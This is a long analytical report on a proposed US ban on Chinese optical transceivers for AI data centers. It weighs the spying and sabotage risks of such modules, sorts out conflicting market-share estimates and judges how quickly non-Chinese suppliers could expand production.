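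The operator decides when to install an update. In NVIDIA's *Networking InfiniBand Cluster Bring-up Procedure*, an administrator selects switches in NVIDIA's management software and clicks an option to upgrade their transceivers. A Chinese manufacturer can therefore normally only supply an update and wait for the operator to install it. Operators do this routinely because updates fix faults.

Many Chinese modules contain American signal-processing chips, which also limit what the manufacturer can do. Cignal AI gives the example of a module sold under Innolight's TeraHop brand with a Marvell chip. That chip is the part that recovers the traffic as bits, and a module maker would find it very hard to add hidden circuits to it. But the module maker normally controls the microcontroller's firmware, which can shut the Marvell chip down.

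### What a module can read

Every bit on a link passes through the modules at its ends, but the modules cannot read the contents if the switch encrypts the traffic first. Cignal AI says hyperscalers in many cases specify MACsec, an Ethernet standard that encrypts traffic on a single link. If the switches handle this encryption, the switch at the far end decrypts the traffic and discards any packet that a module has altered.

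Even with MACsec, a module could still read the Ethernet addresses and the size and timing of packets, which would reveal which machines exchange data and how much. MACsec also does not cover InfiniBand, an alternative to Ethernet that many AI clusters use. Applications can encrypt their own data from end to end, which protects it on any network, but operators may avoid this between AI chips if it slows the chips down.

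Encryption protects data from a transceiver only if it happens before the data reaches the module. In June 2026, OIF (2026) announced a project on MACsec for 1.6T pluggable modules, in which the module's own signal-processing chip would encrypt the data. Such a module would receive readable traffic from the switch, so the encryption would protect the data from someone tapping the fiber but not from the module itself.

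That project deals mainly with links between sites. These links use "coherent" modules, which are more complex and built for longer distances. Cignal AI says non-Chinese companies such as Marvell, Acacia and Ciena dominate that market, so few Chinese modules are likely to gain this kind of access soon.

### Why storing or searching traffic is hard

A full 800-gigabit-per-second link carries 100 gigabytes per second in each direction, or about 8.6 million gigabytes a day.

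Two unusual low-speed modules give an idea of how much memory fits in such a small case. Tulumello, Rivitti and colleagues (*FlexSFP*, 2025) built a 10-gigabit module with a programmable chip that can inspect and change packets. benjojo (*Ghost in the ethernet optic*, 2022) tested a 1-gigabit module from the Russian company Plumspace that contains a small Linux computer.

| Memory | Capacity | Time to fill at 800 gigabits a second |
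|---|---|---|
| On-chip memory in FlexSFP | 13.3 megabits | 17 microseconds |
| Working memory in the Plumspace module | 512 megabytes | 5 milliseconds |
| Storage in the Plumspace module | About 4 gigabytes | 40 milliseconds |
| A one-terabyte drive, for comparison | 1,000 gigabytes | 10 seconds |

A spy would not need all the traffic, however. A password or an encryption key takes up less than 100 bytes, so a module could in principle discard everything else. Finding those bytes would be difficult, because the chip would have to put the lanes back together, find where each packet starts and examine its contents, all at full speed. An ordinary signal-processing chip does not need to do most of this.

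Searching also takes power. FlexSFP drew about 0.6 watts more than an ordinary module just to rewrite the addresses on packets at 10 gigabits a second. An entire 800G module normally draws around 15 watts. Scaling FlexSFP's extra power in proportion to speed would add about 50 watts, but that is an overestimate because FlexSFP uses an older programmable chip, and a purpose-built circuit would need far less. Still, Tulumello and colleagues considered deep inspection of packets out of scope even at 10 gigabits, and they named size, power and heat as the main obstacles to reaching 100 gigabits.

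A hidden circuit that looks for one short pattern is more plausible than one that analyzes all the data. The attacker would have to build it into the signal-processing chip or fit another very fast chip into the case. Some newer modules have no signal-processing chip to alter, because a 2025 standard from OIF lets the switch process the signal instead.

Spying is much easier at low speeds. The Plumspace module, which benjojo bought for about $150, can copy packets of a chosen type to its internal computer, and a premium version of its software can forward selected traffic to a remote machine. Many data centers still use 1-gigabit links for administration, and those links can carry sensitive commands. A ban that began at 3.2T would not cover these slower modules.

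### Getting the data out

To send copied data to the attacker, a module would have to insert extra packets into the normal traffic and get them through the operator's switches and firewalls to the internet. The networks that connect AI chips to one another usually have no direct route to the internet. A module on a link at the edge of the data center would have a better chance, but the operator's monitoring might detect traffic going to an unfamiliar address.

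Small thefts would again be easier than large ones. The computer in the Plumspace module sent at most about 10 megabits a second through an encrypted tunnel. At that rate, it could send a password almost instantly but would need more than nine days to send the weights of an AI model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each. The module could store less than half a percent of the weights at a time, so it would have to collect them in pieces as they crossed the link repeatedly.

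A hidden radio could communicate without using the operator's network. Schneier's *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters* quotes a Reuters report in which people familiar with the matter described undocumented communication devices, including cellular radios, in some Chinese inverters and batteries. Reuters could not determine how many products officials had examined. A transceiver has much less room for a radio than an inverter does, and its metal case and the surrounding racks would weaken the signal.

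The closest published experiment on network hardware is *Reflecthernet* (2026), in which researchers put an implant in a copper Ethernet cable. They aimed a radio signal at the cable and recovered nearly all its data from the reflection at a distance of three meters. The link ran at 100 megabits a second, one eight-thousandth the speed of an 800G module, and a real attacker would need a receiver close to the cable. The experiment shows that someone can hide a working implant in a network part, but it provides little evidence about fast optical modules.

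Fierce Network also noted that stealing data through a transceiver is not very easy. Both equipment vendors it interviewed suspected that the government's real aim was to remove a supply chokepoint.

### Malware in the switch

A switch regularly reads status information from its modules. If the switch's software mishandled a malformed reply, the module could crash the switch or, at worst, make it run malicious code. This is a familiar weakness in devices that accept plug-in parts. *Security Testing of Optical Networking Equipment*, from the Swedish university KTH, describes optical network nodes as complex software systems that can be expected to contain bugs.

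The software is also more likely to contain bugs as the management standard grows. The 2024 revision alone added commands for text descriptions, error statistics and authentication. To exploit this, a module maker would still need to find a bug in the particular software each customer runs, and the customer could fix the bug without replacing the module.

An attacker could also try to use a module to send servers forged network traffic. benjojo thought the Plumspace module could in principle impersonate an internal service that cloud servers rely on, but could not get the feature to work properly. Servers that check the service's identity would reject the forgery. To do this, an 800G module would need packet-handling circuits, which ordinary modules lack.

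An intruder who had taken over a switch might also be able to load malicious firmware into its transceiver modules, where it could survive after the operator reinstalled the switch's software. That risk depends on how well a module checks its firmware updates, so an American module with weak checks could be more vulnerable than a Chinese one with strong checks.

### Failing on command

Researchers call a malicious change to a chip's design a hardware Trojan. *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) divides a Trojan into a trigger, which activates it, and a payload, the harm it does. A Trojan with a rare trigger can pass normal tests because nothing in the tests sets it off. Malicious firmware can work the same way.

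Sabotage could require only very simple malicious code that makes the microcontroller turn off the laser or keep the module from starting. A patent on uspto.report describes a legitimate use of this ability, in which a transceiver's controller disables the transceiver if the host device's check shows that it did not come from an authorized vendor. Sabotage would not require a large memory or a way to send data out of the building, and encryption would not prevent it because the code would not need to read any traffic.

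Triggering the failure is the harder part. A module could be built to fail after a set number of operating hours, without any outside signal, but modules installed in different months would then fail in different months. A signal sent through the network could stop many modules at once, but firewalls and encryption would make it harder for the signal to reach them. A malicious firmware update could also reach many modules if the operator installed it everywhere.

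One failed module does little damage, because the network can usually send traffic another way. The failure might not look suspicious. Tulumello and colleagues note that a common type of laser wears out faster than the electronics around it, so operators expect some modules to fail.

The serious risk is that thousands of modules fail together. An all-optical cluster of 100,000 chips can need 600,000 modules. If half of them failed permanently and each took two minutes to replace, the job would take 10,000 hours of work, or about four days with 100 technicians on duty around the clock. The operator would also need 300,000 spares, which it almost certainly would not have, and finding them could take much longer than installing them.

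An attack like this would probably work only once, and it would destroy the manufacturer's business in the United States. Those drawbacks make an attack unlikely in peacetime, but they would be a weaker deterrent in a war over Taiwan.

### Cignal AI's claim and the FCC's argument

Cignal AI's conclusion that there is "no bona fide security risk" is too strong. The firm's points about management, storage and encryption are good reasons to doubt large-scale spying, but they do not address the risk that a manufacturer could design a module to fail.

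In its July order, the FCC took almost the opposite view of chips and other logic-bearing components. It argued that software protections depend on the hardware beneath them, so a compromised component can weaken the security of a whole device. A malicious chip might intercept, alter or redirect data, or help with sabotage. Antivirus programs and firewalls generally cannot detect malicious circuits, and a software patch may not remove them.

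The FCC said the danger of interception depends on the component's "function, privileges, and integration into the device." A transceiver's function is sensitive because all the traffic on its link passes through it. But it has few privileges, as it cannot read the switch's memory or send it commands. It is also loosely integrated, since a technician can unplug it and replace it with another maker's module.

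The FCC also drew on Chris McGuire's comment that each such component "executes its own firmware beneath the device's operating system." This describes a transceiver poorly, because its firmware runs on a separate processor alongside the switch's operating system. The real-world cases in the FCC's footnotes involve parts with more privileged access than a transceiver has, such as a phone's modem chip, the code that starts a PC and Intel's built-in management processor. None of those cases began with a manufacturer planting a backdoor.

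The FCC's argument about sabotage applies much better to transceivers. The agency noted that compromised logic can lie dormant for years and can disrupt communications without reading any data. Its example was AcidRain, malware that erased modems in Europe in 2022. Hackers put AcidRain on modems that were already in use, so the attack shows how much damage mass failure can do, but it isn't evidence that a manufacturer was involved. The argument that security software cannot inspect the inside of a chip also applies to transceivers. A switch can check whether a module is working, but it cannot reliably detect a hidden instruction to stop working.

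### The public record

There appears to be no public case of a transceiver maker, Chinese or otherwise, building a module to spy or to fail, and no government advisory describing one. Fusion Worldwide, an electronics distributor, says no confirmed data-access incident involving a Chinese transceiver supplier has been publicly reported. Flavio Villanustre of LexisNexis Risk Solutions told Schuman there had been rumors of compromised hardware from China, but did not connect them to transceivers.

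This absence is fairly good evidence against large-scale spying, because American operators have used Chinese modules in enormous numbers and their security teams would have had many chances to notice a steady flow of stolen data. It is weaker evidence against a small, targeted theft, and almost no evidence against sabotage, because a dormant trigger would leave no trace in normal use. Intelligence agencies might also know of cases they have not disclosed.

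Governments appear to tamper with network equipment. *Interdiction in Practice* (2019) describes allegations, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the US National Security Agency intercepted equipment during shipment to install backdoors. The journalist Glenn Greenwald claimed that the agency changed the firmware of Cisco routers this way. If so, an American company's products were compromised without the company having to take part. A foreign agency could try the same with a module made in Malaysia or Texas, and a ban on Chinese suppliers would not stop it.

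### Safeguards short of a ban

Villanustre prefers testing to a ban, and one form of testing is inspecting firmware. Since 2021 the OIF management standard has included an optional way for a switch to read back a module's firmware. But the module supplies the copy, so malicious firmware could return a clean version. A large customer could avoid this problem by demanding the source code and compiling the firmware itself, which would leave the chips as the only remaining concern.

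Chips are much harder to inspect. Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2025), in *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs*, inserted Trojan-like circuits into the designs of large chips, and leading machine-learning detectors failed to find them. The researchers built these circuits to challenge such tools, so some real Trojans might still be detected. But the detectors had access to the chip's design, which someone buying modules usually does not have.

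A module that uses signed firmware checks an update's digital signature before accepting it. This can stop an intruder from loading altered code, but it doesn't help if the manufacturer signs malicious code. The authentication commands that OIF added in 2024 have a similar limit, because they can confirm that a module came from Innolight but not that Innolight is trustworthy. Operators could also require their own approval for updates and test each one on a few modules before installing it widely. Testing would catch obvious faults but could miss malicious code set to activate later.

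Encryption in the switch is the best protection against spying because it works even if the module is malicious. It requires switches that can encrypt at full speed, and it does not prevent link outages.

Mixing suppliers can limit the damage from sabotage, depending on how the operator arranges the modules. Suppose one supplier made half the modules and all of that supplier's modules failed. A link needs a working module at both ends, so if the operator had mixed the suppliers at random, about a quarter of the links would keep working. If it had used the same supplier at both ends of each link, half would keep working.

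The suppliers would also have to be independent of one another. Splitting purchases between Innolight and Eoptolink would protect against one company's faulty firmware, but not against an order from the Chinese government to both. Operators could keep spare modules from non-Chinese suppliers, but while those are scarce, stockpiling them would leave fewer for new clusters.

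## What China's 56% share measures

The 56% figure in coverage of the proposed ban is an estimate of factory capacity, not sales. TrendForce's *China Accounts for 56% of Global Optical Module Manufacturing* was published on 5 August 2026, a day after the first Reuters report. It estimates that Chinese module makers will have about 56% of the world's contract manufacturing capacity this year. Martindale's article of 11 August changed this to 56% of the global market.

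According to the same release, exporters that serve North America, including Innolight, Eoptolink and Cambridge Industries Group, account for about 46% of global capacity. That figure is more useful than the 56% share for judging a US ban, because the other ten points presumably belong to companies that sell mainly within China and would barely be affected.

TrendForce does not define "contract manufacturing", which normally means making goods for another company to sell. Innolight designs its own modules and mostly sells them directly to customers, so TrendForce seems to use the term for module assembly in general. The 56% and 46% are probably shares of the same total, but this is not certain because TrendForce leaves out the word "contract" when it gives the 46%.

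### Capacity, revenue and units

Two other research firms put the Chinese share slightly higher, but they measured sales. Counterpoint Research's *Innolight, Coherent, Lumentum* (2026) gives Chinese companies about 60% of revenue from data center transceivers and nearly two-thirds of units. Cignal AI also gives them roughly 60% of revenue from "datacom" optical components, meaning those used in data centers rather than telecom networks. Cignal AI's *Datacom Optical Component Revenue Doubles to $7.7 Billion in 1Q26* (2026) reports that datacom revenue more than doubled in a year and that suppliers shipped almost 20 million modules of 400G and above in the first quarter of 2026.

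| Companies counted | Measure | Share | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese module makers | Contract manufacturing capacity | 56% | 2026 | TrendForce |
| Chinese exporters to North America | Manufacturing capacity | 46% | 2026 | TrendForce |
| Chinese module makers | Transceiver units | Nearly two-thirds | Probably 2025 | Counterpoint Research |
| Chinese module makers | Datacom transceiver revenue | About 60% | 2025 | Counterpoint Research |
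| Companies with headquarters in China | Datacom component revenue | About 60% | First quarter of 2026 | Cignal AI |
| Innolight, Eoptolink and HG Genuine | Datacom component revenue | 51% | First quarter of 2026 | Cignal AI |
| Innolight | Datacom transceiver revenue | About 27% | 2025 | Counterpoint Research |
| Innolight | Datacom component revenue | 34% | First quarter of 2026 | Cignal AI |

According to Counterpoint, Chinese companies sell two-thirds of the modules and earn 60% of the revenue. If both figures cover the same products and year, other suppliers sell one-third of the modules for 40% of the revenue, and the average Chinese module costs about 25% less than theirs. Chinese companies may not charge less for the same product, though, since other suppliers may sell more of the expensive types.

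The gap between 56% of capacity and two-thirds of units is harder to explain. Together, the figures would mean that Chinese makers got almost 60% more modules out of each unit of capacity than their competitors did. Parts shortages may have left some competitors' production lines underused, but TrendForce and Counterpoint more likely counted different modules or different years. Capacity is also hard to measure, because a line that can make many simple modules may make far fewer complex ones.

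Estimates of Innolight's share are easier to reconcile. In August, Reuters put it at 27%, and Cignal AI objected that its own figure was 34%. Cignal AI's figure for a year earlier was 25%, so 27% is reasonable for 2025 as a whole but out of date for 2026.

Innolight's share also depends on which market is measured. Its 2025 revenue was 38.24 billion yuan, or about $5.3 billion, according to a Reuters report on its draft prospectus carried in DealStreetAsia's *China's Zhongji Innolight moves closer to HK listing* (2026). That is about 28% of the datacom market in Cignal AI's *Datacom Optical Component Revenue Surpasses $19B in 2025* (2026), but 21% of the $24.8 billion that the research firm LightCounting estimated for all optical interconnects, including telecom. Zhongji InnoLight's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) quotes the LightCounting estimate.

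The revenue shares don't measure how much of a module's value comes from China. Innolight's interim report says that chips make up more than half the cost of materials in mainstream high-speed modules, and that the electrical chips for speeds of 200G and above come mainly from foreign suppliers. Part of the 60% therefore goes to foreign companies such as Broadcom, Marvell and Lumentum.

### Companies or factories

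All three research firms sort suppliers by company nationality. TrendForce's title doesn't make this clear, because it attributes 56% of manufacturing to "China". Innolight, a Chinese company, has plants in Suzhou, Tongling and Chengdu, but also in Taiwan and Thailand, so some of the capacity counted as Chinese is outside mainland China. Coherent is American but does some of its manufacturing in China, according to Cignal AI.

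Counting by factory location would remove Innolight's Thai output from the Chinese total and add Coherent's output in China. Counterpoint says final assembly and testing for US orders often take place in Southeast Asia, so the share of American purchases shipped from factories in China may be well below 60%.

Relabeling makes the count even less certain. Cignal AI gives the example of a module that Innolight makes and Cisco sells under its own name. The module would count toward Innolight's share if share is measured by capacity, but might count toward Cisco's if it is measured by final sales. Cignal AI also ranks Nvidia among suppliers of 800G modules, although Nvidia relies heavily on Fabrinet to make them.

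### How much American buyers depend on Chinese makers

China's 56% is a share of the world market, so it does not show how many modules American data centers would lose. Cignal AI's estimate that US hyperscalers account for over 60% of Innolight's business is more relevant, but it measures Innolight's dependence on those customers and does not show how much they depend on Innolight.

The company's own figures support the estimate. The United States provided 61.7% of its revenue in the first quarter of 2026, up from 57.3% for all of 2025, according to the draft prospectus. These percentages include all American customers, not only hyperscalers.

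A rough calculation gives some idea of how much American buyers depend on Chinese suppliers. Innolight's American sales of about $1.6 billion in the first quarter were 21% of the world market. Since Americans bought only part of the world's modules, Innolight must have supplied more than 21% of what they bought. Cignal AI puts Eoptolink's datacom revenue at $1.1 billion. If Eoptolink sold the same proportion to the United States as Innolight did, the two companies together sold Americans about $2.3 billion of equipment.

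| If American buyers made up this share of the world market | Innolight's share of their purchases | Innolight and Eoptolink together |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 42% | 59% |
| Two-thirds | 31% | 44% |

The true figures are probably higher. The table leaves out HG Genuine and the other Chinese makers, and it may miss modules that American companies buy through manufacturers abroad. In the first half of 2026, Innolight got about 62% of its revenue from the United States and only 5.2% from mainland China. Roughly a third came from other places, and some of those modules probably went into equipment built for American customers. Cignal AI says hyperscalers source most of their optics from Chinese manufacturers, which fits the upper half of this range.

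If all the exporters in TrendForce's 46% sold as large a share of their output to the United States as Innolight does, about 28% of the world's capacity would be making modules for American buyers. Cignal AI warns that a ban would put roughly half of the world's capacity in scope, but that figure covers all the capacity of the companies a ban could reach, including what serves buyers in other countries. The American supply at risk is smaller, though still very large.

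#### The fastest modules

Dependence on Chinese suppliers is probably greater at 800G and 1.6T. Caixin puts the combined share of Innolight and Eoptolink at over 60% for 800G and above, compared with the 48% of all datacom component revenue that Cignal AI's numbers imply. Newswav's *From optical modules to chips* gives Innolight alone over 40% of 800G modules in 2025 and an estimated 50% to 70% of 1.6T modules, but it cites no source for these figures, and the 1.6T range is too wide to be very useful.

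Innolight's lead at 800G had also begun to shrink by the third quarter of 2025. Cignal AI's *Optical Component Revenue Reaches Nearly $25B in 2025* (2026) still ranks it first in shipments but reports that Eoptolink, Coherent and Nvidia are catching up. Eoptolink is also Chinese, so a smaller share for Innolight does not necessarily mean less dependence on China.

Counterpoint estimates that overseas buyers, mainly US hyperscalers, provide more than 90% of the leading Chinese makers' revenue from 800G and 1.6T modules. It attributes this to US export controls on AI chips, which it says have limited Chinese cloud companies to smaller clusters that need only 100G or 400G modules. The claim that they need only these slower modules is too strong, since Innolight reports rising deliveries of 800G modules to Chinese cloud companies. But Innolight's sales in mainland China grew by less than 8% in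 the first half of 2026, while its sales elsewhere more than tripled.

Eoptolink depends on foreign buyers to a similar degree. Overseas sales made up 96% of its 2025 revenue of 24.84 billion yuan, according to Quartr's *Eoptolink Technology (300502) Q4 2025 earnings summary* (2026).

Innolight appears to be pulling away from its Chinese rival Eoptolink. Its third-quarter revenue reached 27.8 billion yuan ($4.17 billion), up 172% from a year earlier, according to DIGITIMES's *Zhongji InnoLight revenue and profit more than double in 3Q26* (2026). Eoptolink's was 10.9 billion yuan, up 80% from a year earlier but down 13% from the second quarter, the Shanghai news site 澎湃新闻 (The Paper) reported in October. Because Innolight's revenue was about 2.5 times Eoptolink's, the effect of any restriction aimed at named companies would depend mostly on how it treated Innolight.

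#### Which American companies buy the most

Counterpoint names Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Meta and Google as the American cloud companies most exposed to a ban, but it does not rank them. Stanciuc named Amazon and Microsoft in a headline as the first to pay, a choice that comes from Bloomberg's *US Ban on Chinese Optical Part Hurts Hyperscalers* (2026), which mentioned the two only as examples of hyperscalers that would face higher costs. The headline is not evidence that they buy more Chinese modules than Google or Meta.

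Innolight sells mostly to a few customers. Its five largest provided 81.9% of revenue in the first quarter of 2026, up from 76% in 2025, and the largest alone provided 25.1%, according to Zhitong Finance's *Zhongji Xuchuang (03308) will sell 54.5 million shares globally* (2026). That 25.1% comes to around $700 million in three months.

Nvidia is also an important buyer, although it does not run cloud data centers on the scale of the other four. Starting in 2023, LightCounting treated Nvidia as a separate market segment, alongside Amazon, Google and Meta, and listed Innolight among Nvidia's suppliers, according to Lightwave's *Innolight named as the #1 optical transceiver supplier of 2023*.

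These customers could afford to pay more for modules, so a shortage would matter much more to them than a price rise. Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google spent $164.9 billion on capital projects in the second quarter of 2026. Worldwide sales of datacom optical components were $7.7 billion in the previous quarter. Even if the four companies had bought all of those components, they would have spent less than 5% of that $164.9 billion on them.

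Innolight's customers have so far shown little sign of leaving. The company said in July that it had seen no material cancellations, reductions or delays of orders since the Pentagon put it on the 1260H list in June. But a few weeks is a short time to change suppliers, and the statement predates the first report of the FCC draft.

### How Chinese companies took the lead

Chinese makers took over a business that many competitors had left. Most American and Japanese suppliers were gone by 2020, according to LightCounting in Lightwave's *LightCounting reports leadership shakeups in optical transceiver market* (2023).

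Pluggable modules follow common standards, so buyers can compare several makers' versions, and a company that produces in very large numbers can charge less. This helps explain China's lead, which TrendForce's *AI Optical Interconnect Boom Drives U.S. Firms to Expand Southeast Asia Outsourcing* (2026) credits to scale and low cost in these high-volume products. American companies concentrated on more profitable optics, such as coherent modules and systems that send many wavelengths of light down one fiber.

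Innolight also sold directly to cloud companies, and Eoptolink and HG Genuine later copied the strategy, according to LightCounting's *LightTrends Newsletter*. Cloud companies would become the fastest-growing customers. The Wire China's *Company in the News Zhongji Innolight* (2026) traces Innolight's present parent company, Zhongji, to a business founded in 1987 to make washing machine motors, which acquired Innolight 30 years later.

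The lead was not yet secure in 2022. Innolight and Coherent shared the top two places in LightCounting's ranking for that year, and LightCounting thought that Cisco and Huawei might lead the market by the end of the decade. (Innolight's prospectus cites another consultant, CIC, which puts the company first in every year since 2021.)

Demand from AI clusters then changed the market quickly. In 2023, Nvidia's suppliers, including Innolight and Coherent, reported rising revenue, while every other optical component and module supplier that LightCounting tracked reported a fall. Innolight ranked first that year. Its revenue grew by nearly 90% a year between 2023 and 2025, according to Yicai Global's *China's Innolight Seeks USD8 Billion in Hong Kong's Largest Listing*. By August 2026, LightCounting ranked seven Chinese companies in the top ten, although the Foundation for American Innovation had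 counted eight in May.

Size now protects the leading suppliers from competition. Innolight says its scale lets it accept very large orders and lowers its parts and production costs. A new supplier must also pass each customer's approval process, which includes a factory inspection and separate certification of each product. This favors companies whose modules the customer already uses.

Cheap labor is at most part of the explanation. Counterpoint cites the difficulty of aligning optical parts to within nanometers, removing heat and keeping defects low, all at high volume. Innolight's gross margin on transceivers was 46% in the first half of 2026, up from 39% a year earlier. Shortages have probably helped keep prices up, but a company that competed only on low prices would struggle to earn that much.

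Chinese companies are much weaker in the lasers that go into the modules. TrendForce estimates that they had only 16% of the world's capacity to make the two types in shortest supply in 2025, and expects their current expansion plans to raise this to about 28% by 2028.

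## How quickly other suppliers could replace Chinese modules

Suppliers outside China could not replace Innolight, Eoptolink and HG Genuine within a year or two, because they lack the factories to assemble and test that many modules. They have a better chance of replacing only the new models, which would make up a small share of purchases at first. The speed of replacement depends largely on how fast a few companies can expand, and they have already promised a lot of their future output to other customers.

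### The alternative suppliers

Coherent is the strongest alternative because it makes finished modules and many of the parts inside them, including lasers. Its revenue from July to September 2026 was $2.37 billion, up 50% from a year earlier (Ehsan, 2026, *Coherent Now Sees Growth Above 60% and Its First $4 Billion Quarter*). That total includes industrial lasers and telecom equipment. Cignal AI ranked Eoptolink second in datacom components in the first quarter, with $1.1 billion in sales, so Coherent's datacom component sales that quarter must have been lower.

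Coherent raised its spending on plants and equipment to $776 million in the September quarter, from $104 million a year earlier. Its chief executive, Jim Anderson, expects quarterly revenue to reach $4 billion in the fiscal year ending June 2028. But customers have already booked much of the added output. Webull's *Coherent (COHR.US) Q4 conference call* reports that orders for the fiscal year to June 2027 were basically full by August, and in November Anderson said calendar 2027 was basically booked out.

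Nvidia also has rights to some of Coherent's future capacity for lasers and networking products, which it obtained when it invested $2 billion in the company in March 2026, according to Coherent's *Form 10-K* for the year to June 2026. Some of the growth will come from products other than pluggable modules. Coherent's largest new contract, worth about $20 billion over five years, is for an integrated optics platform called PhotonLink, and revenue from it will not start growing until early 2028.

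Coherent is a US company, but nearly half the floor space at its main sites is in China. Its filing lists about 5.9 million square feet there, compared with 2.3 million in Malaysia and Vietnam combined and 700,000 at its plant in Sherman, Texas. These figures cover the whole company, so they do not show where it makes transceivers. Even so, a ban on everything made in China could reduce Coherent's own supply.

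Lumentum, a major laser maker based in California, manufactures outside China. It left the module business and returned only recently, by acquiring Cloud Light. In August it forecast revenue of about $1.25 billion for the September quarter, more than double the figure a year earlier, as Semiconductor Today reported. It spent $167 million on plants and equipment in the June quarter, mostly to add capacity, according to Statementdog's *Lumentum Holdings Inc. (LITE) 2026 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. Some of that expansion, including work at a plant in Thailand, is for pump lasers, which power the amplifiers on long-distance links and do not add to the supply of data center modules.

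The chipmaker Marvell plans to buy Lumentum. The companies expect to complete the deal in the first half of 2028, according to Semiconductor Today's *Marvell to acquire Lumentum for $115bn, expanding total addressable market to $550bn*. The merged company would make the chip, the laser and the module. But Marvell also sells chips for Chinese modules, so it would have a reason to stay on good terms with Innolight.

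Broadcom is a less likely replacement. It sells lasers and signal-processing chips to module makers, and it is promoting co-packaged optics, which would replace many pluggable modules. Cignal AI says Broadcom, Lumentum and Coherent already sell the most profitable components and "don't want to be in the module manufacturing business." That is consistent with Broadcom's business, but Coherent told investors in November 2025 that it was expanding its module production, according to AllMind AI's *COHR Q1 2026 Earnings Call*.

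Applied Optoelectronics, a Texas company, has been adding production of 800G and 1.6T modules in Texas and Taiwan. But Cignal AI puts its datacom revenue at $81 million in the first quarter of 2026, about 1% of the world market. Innolight sold 32 times as much, so even if Applied Optoelectronics grew tenfold, it would be less than a third of Innolight's present size.

Contract manufacturers could add more assembly capacity. Fabrinet is the most important because it already makes modules for Nvidia. Its main factories are in Thailand, where it was building another factory of about two million square feet in 2025, due for completion around the end of 2026. The new factory will help, but Fabrinet's total revenue in fiscal 2025, including telecom, automotive and other equipment, was about $3.4 billion, as much as Innolight now sells in four months.

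Jabil and Sanmina are much larger than Fabrinet, but transceivers are a small part of their business. Jabil took over Intel's pluggable transceiver lines in 2023. In 2025 both companies announced investments that were mainly for products other than optical modules. Jabil said it would invest $500 million in the southeastern United States to make equipment for AI data centers, and Sanmina agreed to buy the manufacturing business of ZT Systems, which builds servers.

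### From an empty building to an approved module

A new production line needs clean rooms, machines that align lasers with lenses and fibers, and equipment that tests each module at full speed. Coherent warns in its annual filing that permits, clean-room space, machine deliveries and hiring can all delay an expansion. Even after the machines are running, a company may need months to raise its yield, the share of modules that pass their tests. While the yield is low, the line wastes scarce lasers on modules that fail.

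Most people who know how to do this work are in Asia. Coherent had about 51,500 employees in June 2026, nearly nine-tenths of them in manufacturing. Of the total, 44,582 were in the Asia-Pacific region and 3,719 in the Americas. A company expanding in Malaysia or Thailand can bring in experienced staff from its own plants or from nearby companies.

The manufacturer also has to secure parts, and it may not get them even if it can pay. Coherent says suppliers have extended delivery times, rationed products and given priority to other customers. Some buyers of Lumentum's pump lasers have signed three-year contracts that mostly require them to pay even if they do not take delivery. If makers of other scarce parts demand similar terms, a new module maker will have to commit to large purchases before it knows whether any cloud company will approve its product.

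Customer approval, known as qualification, comes near the end. The customer tests sample modules in its own equipment, inspects the factory and gradually increases its orders. Coherent says certain customers will buy only a limited number of evaluation units until they have qualified the production line. They may require requalification when a supplier opens a new line, moves production or switches to a contract manufacturer. Even if Microsoft had used a supplier's 800G module for years, it might still want to test the same module from a new factory.

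The October commentary in 虎嗅 estimated that changing suppliers would take 18 to 24 months in total. Cignal AI agrees that hyperscalers cannot switch easily, but says the lack of factories outside China is the "real problem." It is right about a complete ban, because qualifying a supplier achieves little if the supplier has no modules to sell. Qualification would matter more under a narrower restriction, because a few new production lines could replace the missing volume.

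Companies can order lasers and train staff while a factory is being built, but they cannot qualify a production line until it exists. TrendForce, quoted by I-Connect007, doubts that the industry could add factories, qualify them and move customers to new products all at once. The quickest way to get more modules is to add machines to a plant that already makes an approved model. Fabrinet and Coherent can do this in Southeast Asia, but a newcomer in Ohio would have no such plant to expand.

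### Where the lasers come from

Cignal AI says most high-end lasers come from outside China, and it is right about where companies make the scarce types. TrendForce estimates that China has a small share of that capacity. Among the leading producers, Lumentum has a laser fab in Japan, and Coherent is expanding its indium phosphide production in the United States and Europe. The equipment vendor who told Fierce Network that most lasers "come through China" appears to contradict Cignal AI.

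The vendor's statement could still be true if "through" means that the lasers pass through China. A laser chip made in Japan may go to a Chinese factory for packaging or assembly and reach the United States inside a finished module. Cignal AI notes that high-end lasers are made largely outside China, but that packaging is not. Under a ban on Chinese modules, American buyers could therefore still get most high-end laser chips, but other suppliers would have to package them and assemble the modules.

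The disagreement about what limits production is harder to resolve. Cignal AI says the limit would be assembly, testing and qualified capacity. Coherent's Anderson said in August that indium phosphide capacity was the most important limit on the company's growth. Converge Digest's *Lumentum Revenue Soars 90% as AI Data Center Optics Drive Record Quarter* reports a gap of about 30% between supply and demand for Lumentum's EMLs, lasers with a modulator built into the same chip. Lumentum's Japanese fab had no spare capacity.

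Both accounts can be correct because they describe different situations. The supply of lasers limits production today, when Chinese assembly plants are running. A complete ban would remove those plants from the American market but would not affect the laser fabs outside China. Lasers that Innolight would have used for American orders could go to Fabrinet or Coherent instead, and those companies would then run short of assembly and testing capacity.

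A ban on only new models would free fewer lasers for other manufacturers. Innolight could still make its existing 800G and 1.6T modules for American customers, and new models for everyone else, so it would keep buying lasers in large numbers. Other manufacturers would then have to find both assembly capacity and lasers to replace the banned modules.

The laser shortage should ease before the shortage of assembly capacity does. Coherent doubled its indium phosphide capacity in a year, a quarter ahead of schedule, and plans to more than double it again by the end of 2027. It is moving production to six-inch wafers, which have four times the area of the three-inch wafers common on older lines. Lumentum expected to make over 50% more EMLs in the last quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Silicon photonics modules also need fewer lasers, because one steady laser can supply light to several lanes,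 whereas a module with EMLs needs one for each lane.

### How large the gap could be

Innolight, Eoptolink and HG Genuine had 51% of the $7.7 billion world market in the first quarter of 2026, or about $3.9 billion, according to Cignal AI. If their sales stopped completely, other suppliers would have to increase theirs by roughly 104% (51/49) to make up the difference.

A ban on new models would leave a smaller gap. If new models made up 20% of what customers bought from the three companies, the loss would be 20% of 51%, or about 10% of world supply. The other suppliers would need to produce about 21% more. The 20% and 60% in the table are assumptions chosen to show the range.

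| Illustration | Lost sales per quarter | Share of world supply lost | Extra output needed from the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| New models only, at 20% of purchases | $0.8 billion | 10% | 21% |
| New models only, at 60% of purchases | $2.4 billion | 31% | 62% |
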